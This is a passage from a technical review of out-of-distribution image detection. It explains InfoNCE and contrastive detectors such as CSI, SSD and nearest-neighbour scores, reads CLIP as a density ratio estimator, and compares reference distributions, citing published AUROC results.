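The second step multiplies and divides by $p_{\text{ref}}(x_z)$. The product on the right is now the same for every $z$, so it cancels in Bayes' rule:

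$$P(z\mid x_1,\dots,x_K) = \frac{r^*(x_z)}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} r^*(x_i)}.$$

The network gives each candidate a number $f(x_i)$ and converts these numbers to probabilities with a softmax. InfoNCE is the cross-entropy of the result:

$$L_K = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{e^{f(x_z)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f(x_i)}}\right].$$

As in the binary case, cross-entropy is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the true ones. The odds between any two candidates must then match as well, so $f(x_1)-f(x_2) = \log r^*(x_1) - \log r^*(x_2)$. Rearranged, this means that $f - \log r^*$ has the same value at $x_1$ as at $x_2$. Since that holds for every pair of images, the difference is a constant:

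$$f(x) = \log \frac{p_{\text{ID}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)} + C.$$

The loss does not determine $C$. If three candidates have ratios of 9, 1 and 0.5, the first is the ID image with probability 9/10.5, or 0.857. Multiplying all three ratios by ten leaves this probability unchanged, at 90/105. Like the class-balance factor in the logistic estimator, $C$ does not affect the ranking. The true ratio averages one over the reference distribution, so a user who needs its actual value can estimate $C$ after training as the log of the average of $e^{f}$ over reference images. A few images with very large outputs can dominate that average.

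*Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues, 2025) fixes the constant during training instead. It adds another possible answer, the "anchor", for the case where all $K$ candidates come from the reference. Its probability is $\nu/(\nu+\sum_i r(x_i))$, where $\nu$ controls how often this case occurs. With $\nu = 1$ and the three ratios above, the anchor's probability is 1/11.5, or 0.087. Multiplying the ratios by ten lowers it to 0.009, so the scale now affects the loss.

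The anchored loss is ordinary NCE when there is a single candidate, and InfoNCE when there are several candidates and $\nu = 0$. NCE and InfoNCE therefore belong to one family and have the same ideal ranking. But InfoNCE used directly in this way has performed close to chance in at least one comparison on CIFAR-10.

### Two views of the same image

Most work with InfoNCE uses no reference images. In van den Oord and colleagues' speech experiments, the network summarizes a recording up to some moment and must pick out what comes a few steps later. The usual version for images is SimCLR, a training method that makes two altered copies, or views, of every image in a batch by random cropping, flipping and color changes. For each view, the network must find the other view of the same image among the remaining views in the batch.

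Let $v$ be the view in hand and $x$ a candidate. The positive comes from $p(x\mid v)$, the distribution of second views given the first, and the negatives come from $p(x)$, the distribution of views over all training images. The derivation above goes through with these two in place of $p_{\text{ID}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$, with one change. The softmax only ever compares candidates for the same $v$, so the constant can be different for every $v$:

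$$f(x,v) = \log\frac{p(x\mid v)}{p(x)} + c(v).$$

The first term is the pointwise mutual information of the two views, which measures how much more probable $x$ becomes once $v$ is known. Poole, Ozair and colleagues point out in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) that the second term can be any function of $v$. The same free term appears in *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) and in *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning* (2025). Ryu and colleagues conclude that one cannot compute mutual information by plugging a critic with this free term into the definition.

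A more basic problem for OOD detection is that both densities in this ratio describe ID images. Suppose a training set is 90% dogs and 10% ships, and each view reveals only which of the two it shows. The ratio is 1/0.9 for two dog views and 1/0.1 for two ship views, or 0.11 and 2.30 on the log scale. If $c(v)$ is zero, pairs from the rarer class score higher, which is the opposite of what a density would give. Adding 3 to every output for which $v$ is a dog leaves the softmax probabilities, and so the loss, unchanged, but makes the dog pairs score higher. Neither ordering gives any information about an OOD image, such as a picture of a house number.

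The critic measures what two views have in common, so what the network learns depends on the choice of positives and negatives. Van den Oord and colleagues tested this on speech by training a linear classifier on the features to recognize phones, the individual sounds of speech. Accuracy was 64.6% with negatives from many speakers. Excluding negatives from the current recording lowered it to 57.3%, but accuracy returned to 64.6% when the remaining negatives all came from the same speaker as the recording. A likely explanation is that the network can reject negatives from other speakers by voice alone, without learning anything about the sounds.

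### The log K ceiling

Mutual information is the average of the pointwise term over matching pairs. InfoNCE gives a lower bound on it:

$$I \ge \log K - L_K.$$

The loss cannot go below zero, so the estimate cannot exceed $\log K$. With 256 candidates, this ceiling is about 5.5 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms), or 8 bits. Always finding the positive among 256 candidates shows only that the network can tell 256 things apart.

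The mutual information between two views of a photograph easily exceeds this ceiling. If the views of 50,000 training images never overlap, one view is enough to identify its image, and the mutual information is $\log 50{,}000$, or 10.8 nats. The estimate from 256 candidates would be at most about half of that. Ryu and colleagues prove a tighter limit, which shows that the bound falls short even when the true value is at or below the ceiling. When the true divergence is 2 bits, four candidates give at most 1.19 bits, although $\log_2 4$ is 2. With 64 candidates the limit is 1.93 bits, and no finite number of candidates raises it to 2.

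The ceiling applies to $\log K - L_K$ and not to the critic. The optimal $f$ in the derivation does not depend on $K$. Poole and colleagues note that small batches are therefore enough to fit the critic, and that only evaluating the mutual information requires large ones. A detector that ranks images never computes the bound, so the ceiling doesn't limit its AUROC directly.

There is an indirect effect, however, because very different ratio estimates have almost the same loss once the positive is easy to find. For example, if the positive has a ratio of $e^{10}$ and each of 255 negatives has a ratio of 1, the loss is 0.012 nats. Raising the estimate for the positive to $e^{20}$ multiplies it by 22,000 but lowers the loss by less than 0.012 nats. Adding negatives helps only slowly, because the loss in this example grows roughly in proportion to $K$, while ratios can differ by many powers of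 ten.

### Similarity, norms and rotated images

A detector that scores images with a network trained on pairs of views needs something to compare a test image with, usually the ID training set. It keeps the trained encoder, which turns an image $x$ into a feature vector $z(x)$, and measures how well the test image's features fit among those of the training images.

Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, multiply two quantities:

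$$s(x) = \max_m \cos\big(z(x_m), z(x)\big)\cdot \lVert z(x)\rVert.$$

The first is the cosine similarity to the nearest training image $x_m$, and the second is the length of the feature vector. SimCLR's loss contains only cosine similarities, so it does not explicitly constrain the length, but Tack and colleagues found that length helps to detect OOD images. Their intuition is that training tends to lengthen the features of ID images. This is an empirical regularity and does not follow from the derivation of the InfoNCE optimum.

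With one CIFAR-10 class as ID and the other nine as OOD, the score had an average AUROC of 0.879 under plain SimCLR training. The average fell to 0.557 without random cropping and to 0.788 without the color changes. Cropping forces the network to match views that share an object but not a pixel layout, and most of the detection performance seems to depend on this.

CSI ("contrasting shifted instances") creates additional negatives by rotating each training image by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and treating the rotated copies as different images. The network also has to predict the rotation. Tack and colleagues intend the rotated copies as stand-ins for OOD images, much like a reference set. With both additions, and a score that sums over the rotations, the average rose from 0.879 to 0.943. When they instead treated rotations as further views of the same image, it dropped to 0.765. SimCLR and CSI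 features classified CIFAR-10 about equally well (90.5% and 90.2% accuracy), so the gain was specific to detection.

Tack and colleagues also tried real outlier images as negatives, and performance got worse. They attribute this to the loss, which makes the network tell the outlier images apart from one another as well as from the ID images. Placing one ID image among reference images avoids this, because the network never has to distinguish one reference image from another.

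With all of CIFAR-10 as ID and no class labels, the full CSI score had an AUROC of 0.998 on SVHN and 0.892 on CIFAR-100. On the same tests, Glow gave SVHN higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10, and correcting the likelihood with a compressor still left CIFAR-100 hard to detect. On a widely used resized version of LSUN, CSI's AUROC was 0.975, but Tack and colleagues found that faulty resizing had left artifacts that make these images easy to detect. On a corrected version, the AUROC was 0.903.

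### Gaussian distance

A second group of detectors fits a Gaussian distribution to the ID features and scores a test image by its Mahalanobis distance from the mean $\mu$:

$$d(x) = (z(x)-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z(x)-\mu).$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the features, so the formula scales distance in each direction by the features' spread in that direction. For a single Gaussian, the log density is $-d/2$ plus a constant, so ranking by distance is the same as ranking by density. Scoring by this distance therefore applies the density-only approach that failed on pixels to features instead.

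In *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020), Winkens, Bunel and colleagues used class labels. They trained a wide ResNet-50 with SimCLR's loss, then with that loss and a classification loss together. They fitted one Gaussian per class to the network's features and scored each image by its highest density under any of these Gaussians. With CIFAR-10 as ID, the AUROC was 0.995 on SVHN and 0.929 on CIFAR-100. With CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, it was 0.783.

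Their ablation separates the effect of contrastive training from that of label smoothing, a change to the classification targets that tightens the class clusters. Without either, the three results were 0.967, 0.811 and 0.639. Label smoothing alone raised them to 0.992, 0.908 and 0.741. Adding contrastive training raised them by a further 0.003, 0.021 and 0.042, with the largest gain on the hardest pair. The worst remaining errors on CIFAR-100 included pickup trucks and buses, which resemble CIFAR-10's trucks and automobiles.

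In *SSD*, Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal (2021) trained a ResNet-50 without labels, using SimCLR's loss, and fitted a single Gaussian to all the ID features. With CIFAR-10 as ID, the AUROC was 0.996 for SVHN and 0.906 for CIFAR-100, the same as for a network trained with labels and scored in the same way. With CIFAR-100 as ID, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 was 0.696, against 0.553 for the supervised network. The method failed on ImageNet-O, a set of images that ImageNet classifiers tend to mistake for their own classes, with an AUROC of 0.452 against the supervised network's 0.755.

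Their experiments with the temperature $\tau$ suggest that the accuracy of the underlying density ratio has little to do with these results. SimCLR's critic is $\cos/\tau$, so at $\tau = 0.5$, the setting in their main experiments, it ranges only from −2 to 2, and the largest estimated ratio is at most $e^4$, or 55, times the smallest. This is far too narrow for pairs of views whose true log ratio may be around 10. Lowering $\tau$ to 0.1 widens the range to $e^{20}$, yet in a smaller network the AUROC on CIFAR-100 fell from 0.895 to 0.855, and at $\tau = 0.001$ it was 0.667. Sehwag and colleagues attribute this to the loss saturating early at low temperatures, which stops the features from improving. The anchor of Ryu and colleagues is further evidence, since it made mutual information estimates much more accurate but did not improve the features for other tasks.

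### Kernel density and nearest neighbors

Fitting a Gaussian makes a strong assumption about how the features are distributed. Kernel density estimation avoids this assumption by placing a small bump on every training feature and adding the bumps up. *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry, 2022) compares this score with Mahalanobis distance on the same networks. One of the networks was trained with MoCo, a contrastive method that matches views as SimCLR does but takes its negatives from a queue of earlier batches.

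With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution (ID) set and SVHN as the out-of-distribution set, MoCo features gave an AUROC of 0.574 when scored by kernel density and 0.908 when scored by Mahalanobis distance. The features were identical, so the whole gap is due to the scoring rule. Unlike the kernel density score, the Mahalanobis score used class labels to fit a separate Gaussian to each class. Kernel density sometimes did worse than chance, with an AUROC on MNIST of 0.462 when CIFAR-10 was the ID set and 0.307 when CIFAR-100 was. It reached 0.950 on SVHN with a supervised network, so it can work when the features suit it.

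| Detector | Class labels | Score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 as ID, CIFAR-10 as OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSI, Tack and colleagues | None | Similarity × norm, with rotations | 0.998 | 0.892 | – |
| SSD, Sehwag and colleagues | None | One Gaussian | 0.996 | 0.906 | 0.696 |
| Winkens and colleagues | Training and scoring | Gaussian per class | 0.995 | 0.929 | 0.783 |
| MoCo, Keshtmand and colleagues | None | Kernel density | 0.574 | 0.576 | 0.569 |
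| MoCo, Keshtmand and colleagues | Scoring only | Gaussian per class | 0.908 | 0.784 | 0.614 |

(AUROC. CIFAR-10 is the ID set except in the last column.)

Keshtmand and colleagues attribute the poor kernel density results to the missing labels, without which the features do not group well. This explanation does not hold in general, because SSD reached 0.996 on SVHN without any labels. The rescaling in SSD's Mahalanobis distance may explain the difference. Sehwag and colleagues found that the directions in which ID features vary most are the least useful for telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, and these directions dominate any ordinary distance. But the two studies also differ in temperature (0.07 against 0.5), length of training and batch size, so comparing them doesn't show which factor caused the difference in results.

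Nearest-neighbor scores are closely related to kernel density estimates. If $r$ is the distance from the test image's features to the $k$-th nearest of $n$ training features in $d$ dimensions, the density there is roughly $k/(n V_d r^d)$, where $V_d$ is the volume of a unit ball. The logarithm of this estimate is a constant minus $d\log r$, so ranking images by $r$ also ranks them by estimated density.

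*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming et al., 2022) applies this score to features of unit length. Its networks were trained with labels, and the contrastive version treats all images of a class as positives for one another. With CIFAR-10 as ID, the score on the contrastive network had an average AUROC of 0.979 over five far-OOD sets, compared with 0.972 for a Gaussian score on the same network and 0.946 for nearest neighbors on a network without contrastive training. CIFAR-100 images were much harder to detect. At a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, the nearest-neighbor detector also accepted 39% of the CIFAR-100 images, and the Gaussian one 46%.

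Ming, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, trained the main contrastive detectors on CIFAR-100 with the same network architecture. The average AUROCs were 0.842 for a SimCLR and classification hybrid, 0.848 for CSI, 0.859 for the Gaussian score and 0.861 for nearest neighbors. Their method, which pushes the centers of the classes apart during training, reached 0.877, but on Places365 it scored 0.734 against 0.799 for the Gaussian score. The differences between contrastive detectors, when all use the same architecture and have labels available, are much smaller than the gap Keshtmand and colleagues found between two scores on one set of MoCo features.

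### Putting a second density back

All of these scores estimate how common a test image's features are among ID images. They don't divide by a reference density, so their implicit reference is uniform in feature space. For features of unit length, this reference consists of images whose features are spread evenly over a sphere. Such images may be closer to a mixture of ordinary photographs than to the random noise of a uniform pixel reference, which would help explain why density works better on features than on pixels.

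Some detectors do include a second density. In a variant of SSD, Sehwag and colleagues assume access to a few examples from the OOD set and score an image by

$$d_{\text{ID}}(x) - d_{\text{OOD}}(x),$$

the difference between its Mahalanobis distances to the two groups. Since each distance is −2 times a Gaussian log density plus a constant, this difference is −2 times the log density ratio of the two Gaussians, plus a constant. With five examples from each OOD class, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against a CIFAR-100 ID set rose from 0.696 to 0.783, and for ImageNet-O from 0.452 to 0.933. With 1,000 examples, the CIFAR-10 result was 0.894. The network was the same throughout, so features that performed worse than chance on ImageNet-O under a density score did contain the information needed to detect it. These figures come from a much easier task, however, because the second density describes the very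 OOD set used in the test.

Hofmann, Schmid and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-based Hopfield Boosting for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use a large set of general outlier images instead. They store the features $x_i$ of 50,000 ID images and $o_j$ of 50,000 outlier images, and score a test feature $z$ by

$$s(z) = \frac1\beta\log\sum_i e^{\beta x_i^\top z} - \frac1\beta\log\sum_j e^{\beta o_j^\top z}.$$

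For features of unit length, $e^{\beta x_i^\top z}$ is proportional to $e^{-\beta\lVert x_i - z\rVert^2/2}$, a Gaussian centered on $x_i$. Each sum is therefore a kernel density estimate, and the score is the log ratio of the ID feature density to the outlier feature density, divided by $\beta$. On CIFAR-10, the average AUROC over six OOD sets was 0.996. Hofmann and colleagues report that the first term alone does reasonably well, but the difference does better. Training contributed more than the form of the score. The network also learned to separate ID features from outlier features, and without that part of the loss the average AUROC fell to 0.885.

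### CLIP as a density ratio estimator

CLIP is a pair of networks that maps images and captions into one feature space. Its training loss is InfoNCE in both directions, so each caption has to find its image and each image its caption. Uchiyama, Yanagi and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator*, read its similarity scores as density ratios. For an image $i$ and a text $t$ with features $v_i$ and $v_t$,

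$$\frac{p(i\mid t)}{p(i)} = \frac{e^{a\, v_i^\top v_t}}{Z(t)},$$

where $a$ is a learned scale and $Z(t)$ is the average of the numerator over all images. The free term from the derivation is back, now as $\log Z(t)$. The same equation holds with images and texts exchanged and a normalizer $Z(i)$. By Bayes' rule the two ratios are equal, so if both equations held exactly, $Z(i)$ would equal $Z(t)$ for every pair and both would be a single constant. Real networks fit the equations only approximately, and the normalizers can vary.

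The variation in $Z(t)$ doesn't affect how images are ranked when the text is fixed, because $Z(t)$ is then the same for every image. Similarity to the caption "a photo of a dog" therefore ranks images by how much more probable they are among pictures with that caption than among CLIP's training images in general. This is a ratio of ID density to reference density, where the caption defines the ID distribution and the training images are the reference. An ID set with several classes needs several captions, and its ratio is a weighted sum of the ratios for each caption. The normalizers no longer cancel in this sum, but one can estimate each from a sample of general images.

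Uchiyama and colleagues tested two applications of the ratio, neither of which was OOD detection. In the first, they trained new CLIP models on 12 million captioned images and weighted each image by its estimated ratio for one prompt, such as "A photo of pets". Partway through training, accuracy on a pet-recognition dataset was 2 to 8 percentage points higher than without weights. In the second, they used the ratios to estimate how far an image shifts the distribution of captions. Photographs with a large shift had varied content, including non-English text, while those with a small shift shared common themes such as sports. This resembles the example of the dogs and ships, where the rarer kind of image had the stronger dependence. They then selected training data by this measure and got results competitive with those from a standard filtered collection.

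The weighting experiment tests the ratio's numerical accuracy only loosely. To prevent numerical overflow, Uchiyama and colleagues lowered the scale $a$ from almost 100 to 10, which amounts to taking roughly the tenth root of each estimated ratio. A true ratio of a million would become a weight of about 4. This change would not affect a detector with one fixed caption, because taking a root doesn't change the order of the images.

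## Which reference images should the classifier be trained against?

Suppose that each input is a single number and that the ID distribution is a standard Gaussian, N(0, 1), with mean 0 and variance 1. If the reference is a Gaussian of the same width centered at 2, the log density ratio is a straight line:

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{ID}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)} = -\frac{x^2}{2} + \frac{(x-2)^2}{2} = 2 - 2x.$$

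The score is 2 at $x = 0$, the most typical ID value, and −2 at the center of the reference. At $x = -6$ it is 14. The detector therefore rates −6 as far more in-distribution than 0, although the ID distribution produces a value that low only about once in a billion draws.

The exact log ratio is 14, so this is not an estimation error. The density at −6 is tiny under the ID distribution, but it is another 1.2 million times smaller under the reference. If −6 must have come from one of these two distributions, it almost certainly came from the ID one, but an OOD input may come from neither.

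With a wider reference, N(0, 16), which has a standard deviation of 4, the log ratio becomes

$$\log 4 - \frac{x^2}{2} + \frac{x^2}{32} \approx 1.39 - 0.47x^2.$$

The score is now 1.39 at $x = 0$ and −15.5 at $x = -6$, so the detector rejects the remote point. The wide reference does have a cost, which shows up when the OOD inputs come from N(2, 1):

| Reference | AUROC, OOD inputs from N(2, 1) | AUROC, OOD inputs from N(−6, 1) |
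|---|---|---|
| N(2, 1) | 0.921 | Below 0.001 |
| N(0, 16) | 0.855 | Above 0.999 |

The narrow reference is optimal against OOD inputs that match it, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, but it fails completely against those on the other side. The wide reference loses some accuracy on the inputs that match the narrow one, but it works on both sides. A density ratio carries little information about inputs that the reference does not cover.

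A wide reference is useful for images only if it covers many kinds of plausible image. In the Gaussian example, ranking by the ratio to N(0, 16) gives the same order as ranking by the ID density, since both fall with distance from zero. On photographs, ranking by density can put pictures of house numbers above the ID images.

### Random noise and corrupted copies

*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke et al., 2022) recommends a reference with positive density for every possible input, so that the classifier has a well-defined target everywhere. Even N(2, 1) meets this condition, because a Gaussian density is never exactly zero. In practice, the reference also has to produce training samples near the inputs the detector will face.

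Uniform random noise meets the formal condition. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a classifier to tell CIFAR-10 images from such noise. The loss fell almost to zero within a few passes through the data, and the AUROC on new noise was 1.000. On real images, the AUROC was 0.712 for SVHN, 0.473 for CIFAR-100, 0.351 for CelebA and 0.347 for LSUN.

In theory, this classifier should rank images exactly as the ID density does. But a PixelCNN++ density model in the same comparison had an AUROC of 0.071 on SVHN and 0.890 on LSUN, so the two methods failed on opposite test sets. Uniform noise almost never resembles a photograph, so training barely constrains the scores of unfamiliar photographs. Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute the differences to random fluctuation.

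Corrupted copies of the ID images are much closer to real photographs, but they did little better. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a classifier against CIFAR-10 images with 10% of their pixels altered, the kind of reference that Ren and colleagues had used with two density models, and got an AUROC of 0.551 on SVHN and 0.471 on CIFAR-100. They also reran the two density models with Ren and colleagues' code and settings, and got 0.126 on SVHN, compared with about 0.93 originally. Ren and colleagues' result may therefore depend on details of training as well as on the reference.

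### Crops of the ID images or a broad collection

Zhang and colleagues compared two references made from natural images. For the first, which they call local, they cut random squares 16 to 30 pixels wide from the ID training images and enlarged them back to 32×32 pixels. The crops keep the textures and edges of ID images, so dividing by their density should cancel these features and leave the content. The second, which they call universal, is the cleaned set of 300,000 Tiny Images.

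The classifier was a WideResNet-28-10, a residual network with 28 layers and ten times the usual number of channels. It trained for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data) on batches of 256 images. The results are averages over five runs:

| ID set | OOD set | AUROC, local reference | AUROC, universal reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.980 | 0.982 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.547 | 0.859 |
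| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.370 | 0.973 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.583 | 0.965 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.982 | 0.879 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.477 | 0.644 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 0.950 | 0.838 |
| CIFAR-100 | CelebA | 0.385 | 0.905 |

With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution set, both references worked on SVHN, but only the universal one worked on the other three sets. With the local reference, LSUN scenes scored as more familiar than CIFAR-10 test images. Another table in the same paper gives 0.972 for the local reference on SVHN, which doesn't change the conclusion.

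A likely weakness of the local reference is that enlarging a crop blurs it, so a classifier can recognize reference images by their blur instead of their content. Bitterwolf and colleagues warn about this kind of shortcut. They found that when ID and reference images are resized differently, the classifier reaches 100% training accuracy but does not generalize to OOD test sets. A classifier that relies on blur would flag SVHN, whose images are unusually smooth, but miss CIFAR-100, whose images are about as sharp as CIFAR-10's.

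Blur does not fully explain the results. The same kind of reference gave an AUROC of 0.370 on LSUN with CIFAR-10 as ID and 0.950 with CIFAR-100 as ID. This difference suggests that the scores of LSUN images depended mostly on how the network happened to extrapolate. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their crops represent only a small part of the images with natural local features, and they leave constructing better ones to future work.

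The universal reference was weaker with CIFAR-100 as ID. It reached only 0.644 on CIFAR-10 and did worse than the local reference on SVHN and LSUN. In Zhang and colleagues' histograms, the log ratios of CIFAR-100 test images are widely spread and overlap heavily with those of the OOD sets. This is plausible, since a hundred kinds of object have more in common with a general collection of web pictures than ten kinds do.

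On gray-scale images, the universal reference did better or equally well in every test. With FashionMNIST as ID, it raised the AUROC from 0.731 to 0.973 on MNIST and from 0.690 to 0.958 on KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters. The reference images were gray-scale versions of web pictures, and probably few of them looked like handwriting. A broad reference can therefore help detect OOD images even when it contains few similar ones.

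### The same reference with density models

In *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020) explain why a density model of Tiny Images makes a good denominator. They took the difference between each pixel and the average of its 3×3 neighborhood, estimated how common each difference is, and summed the log probabilities over each image. This crude score had a rank correlation above 0.83 with the likelihood from a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10.

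Glow models trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and Tiny Images also ranked images almost identically, with correlations above 0.96. Most of the likelihood therefore reflects local smoothness, which all natural images share. Dividing the likelihood by the density of a general image collection can cancel this shared part.

The cancellation requires the two models to make similar errors. When a PixelCNN++ replaced Glow as the model of Tiny Images while Glow still modeled the ID images, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN fell from 0.939 to 0.166, although the reference images were the same. Schirrmeister and colleagues explain that the PixelCNN++ fits the CIFAR sets much better than Glow does but has less of an advantage on SVHN. A classifier avoids this problem because a single network produces the whole ratio.

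In Zhang and colleagues' comparison with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution dataset, the classifier scored higher than the matched pairs of density models on every test set. The better of the two pairs reached 0.944 on SVHN, 0.668 on CIFAR-100 and 0.929 on LSUN. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution dataset, the classifier scored higher on CIFAR-10 (0.644 against 0.545), but the PixelCNN++ pair scored higher on SVHN (0.900 against 0.879) and LSUN (0.876 against 0.838).

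The largest advantage was on the near-OOD pair with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution dataset. The comparison shows that a good result with this reference doesn't require a density model. However, estimating the ratio directly may not have caused the whole improvement, because the network changed as well as the method.

### The same noise on both sides

Zhang and colleagues also add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every training image, both ID and reference. They do this because the ratio is undefined where the reference density is zero. The noise blurs the density, which makes it positive everywhere.

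Adding noise only to the reference images would create a new problem, because the classifier could separate the two sets by their noise level alone. With the same noise on both sides, this cue disappears, and the classifier estimates

$$\tilde r(x) = \frac{(p_{\text{ID}} * p_n)(x)}{(p_{\text{ref}} * p_n)(x)},$$

where $p_n$ is the noise density and $*$ denotes the blurring (convolution). Zhang and colleagues call this the spread density ratio. They assume that such weak noise leaves the content of an image intact.

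With the universal reference and either CIFAR-10 or FashionMNIST as ID, the test AUROC over 1,000 epochs was higher and much more stable with the noise than without it.

Better coverage probably doesn't explain this improvement. In the Gaussian example, adding noise of this size to both sides changes the log ratio from $2-2x$ to $(2-2x)/1.01$. The remote point scores 13.9 and still ranks far above zero.

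The effect on coverage is even smaller for images. Consider the blurred density around a single reference image, and a second image that differs from it by 0.2 in each of its 3,072 pixel values. The density at the second image is lower by a factor of

$$\exp\left(\frac{3072 \times 0.2^2}{2 \times 0.1^2}\right) = e^{6144}.$$

With the noise added, the ratio is defined at the second image, but training will never sample anything near it. The noise more likely helps by hiding faint traces of resizing or compression that would reveal an image's source. It also makes individual training images harder to memorize.

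### ID images in the reference

The second part is to add the ID training images to the reference set. Zhang and colleagues do this because their model assumes that the reference covers everything the ID distribution can produce. Let $\alpha$ be the share of ID images in the enlarged reference and $r = p_{\text{ID}}/p_{\text{ref}}$ the original ratio. The classifier now estimates

$$\frac{p_{\text{ID}}(x)}{\alpha\, p_{\text{ID}}(x) + (1-\alpha)\, p_{\text{ref}}(x)} = \frac{r(x)}{\alpha\, r(x) + 1 - \alpha},$$

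where the right-hand side follows from dividing the numerator and denominator by $p_{\text{ref}}(x)$. Like Hido and colleagues' ratio, whose denominator also contained ID data, it increases with $r$ for any $\alpha$ below one, so the ranking and the ideal AUROC stay the same. It also has a ceiling, because it approaches $1/\alpha$ as $r$ grows.

Pooling the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with the 300,000 reference images would make $\alpha$ equal to 1/7, so the ratio could not exceed 7. Original ratios of 0.01, 1, 100 and 10,000 would become about 0.012, 1, 6.6 and 7. Pooling compresses the high ratios and barely changes the low ones, which suits a detector.

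The ceiling also limits how far the classifier can lower its loss by memorizing its training set. Without mixing, an ID training image always has the label 1, so a flexible network can keep lowering its loss by pushing its output for that image toward a probability of 1. With mixing and balanced batches, the same image has the label 1 seven times as often as the label 0, so the best output is a probability of 7/8, even for a network that has memorized every image.

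A ratio with a ceiling also has statistical advantages. In *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison*, Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues (2011) studied the ratio to the same mixture, which they call the relative density ratio. They show that when an estimated ratio is used to measure the distance between two distributions, the error depends on the largest value of the true ratio. This value can be infinite even for two Gaussians, for example when the numerator is N(0, 1) and the denominator is N(0.5, 1) or a narrower Gaussian centered at 0. With 300 samples from each distribution, their estimates tended to improve as $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 0.5 and 0.95.

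A large $\alpha$ is riskier for detection than for measuring a distance. At $\alpha = 0.9$, original ratios of 10 and 100 become 1.10 and 1.11, so a small error can reverse their order.

Schmier, Koethe and Straehle (2022), in *Positive Difference Distribution for Image Outlier Detection*, observed such a decline with a ratio of two density models. They used the horse class of CIFAR-10 as the ID set and ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, as the reference, with a growing share of horses mixed in. The AUROC fell as the share of horses approached 100%, although in theory any share below 100% gives the same ranking.

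Mixing also doesn't improve coverage, because it preserves the order of the scores, including any mistakes in it. With $\alpha = 1/7$ and the narrow reference N(2, 1), the ratio at $x = 0$ falls from 7.4 to 3.9 and the ratio at $x = -6$ falls from 1.2 million to just under 7, so the remote point still ranks first. Zhang and colleagues do not report how much mixing contributed to their results, so its practical value for this classifier remains unclear.

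### A single class as the reference

Schmier and colleagues also tested a narrow reference on photographs. The ID set was the deer class of CIFAR-10, and the OOD test images came from the eight classes other than deer and horse. The score was again a ratio of two densities, each estimated by a normalizing flow (an invertible network of the same family as Glow) fitted to MoCo features instead of pixels.

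The AUROC was 0.965 with ImageNet as the reference, but fell to 0.756 when the reference contained only CIFAR-10 horses. A flow fitted to the deer, with no reference, scored higher than 0.756. Some test images from the other eight classes had higher ratios than any of the deer, just as −6 outranks 0 in the Gaussian example.

A horse reference makes sense if the detector only has to find horses, which are the hardest class to tell from deer in these features. In the test on horses, the AUROC leveled off at about 0.95 once the reference contained enough of them. But reference images that improve detection of a known type of OOD image can worsen detection of all the others.

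Schmier and colleagues propose replacing the ratio with a difference. They train one flow to give high likelihood to ID images and low likelihood to reference images. They prove that the flow's density at the optimum is proportional to $p_{\text{ID}}(x) - p_{\text{ref}}(x)$ where this difference is positive, and zero elsewhere. In the Gaussian example with the narrow reference, the difference is 0.345 at $x = 0$ and about 0.000000006 at $x = -6$, so the remote point ranks last.

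With the horse reference, this score fell only from 0.967 to 0.93. It is also insensitive to ID images in the reference. If their share is $\alpha$, the difference becomes $(1-\alpha)(p_{\text{ID}} - p_{\text{ref}})$, and normalizing it gives back the original density. In the test with horses as ID, the AUROC stayed almost constant even when ID images made up 90% of the reference.

The method gains this stability but has to learn a density again. Where the reference density is close to zero, the difference is essentially the ID density, which ranks images badly when learned from raw pixels. Schmier and colleagues did find lower performance when they trained their flows directly on images.

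These experiments used flows, and a classifier might extrapolate differently. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a classifier to tell CIFAR-10 from SVHN, using a network that also learned the ten CIFAR-10 classes. It separated new SVHN images from CIFAR-10 perfectly, but its AUROC was only 0.651 on CelebA, 0.552 on CIFAR-100 and 0.373 on LSUN. It did better on artificially smoothed noise, with an AUROC of 0.989, probably because SVHN images are also smooth.

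### When the reference resembles the test images

Broad references worked best in all of these comparisons. But in the standard test, which is telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, both datasets are labeled subsets of the standard broad reference, 80 Million Tiny Images. The ID, reference and OOD images therefore all come from one collection and went through the same processing.

The ideal reference has the same distribution as the OOD images. A Tiny Images reference is closer to this ideal when the OOD test set is CIFAR-100 than it would be with most other test sets.

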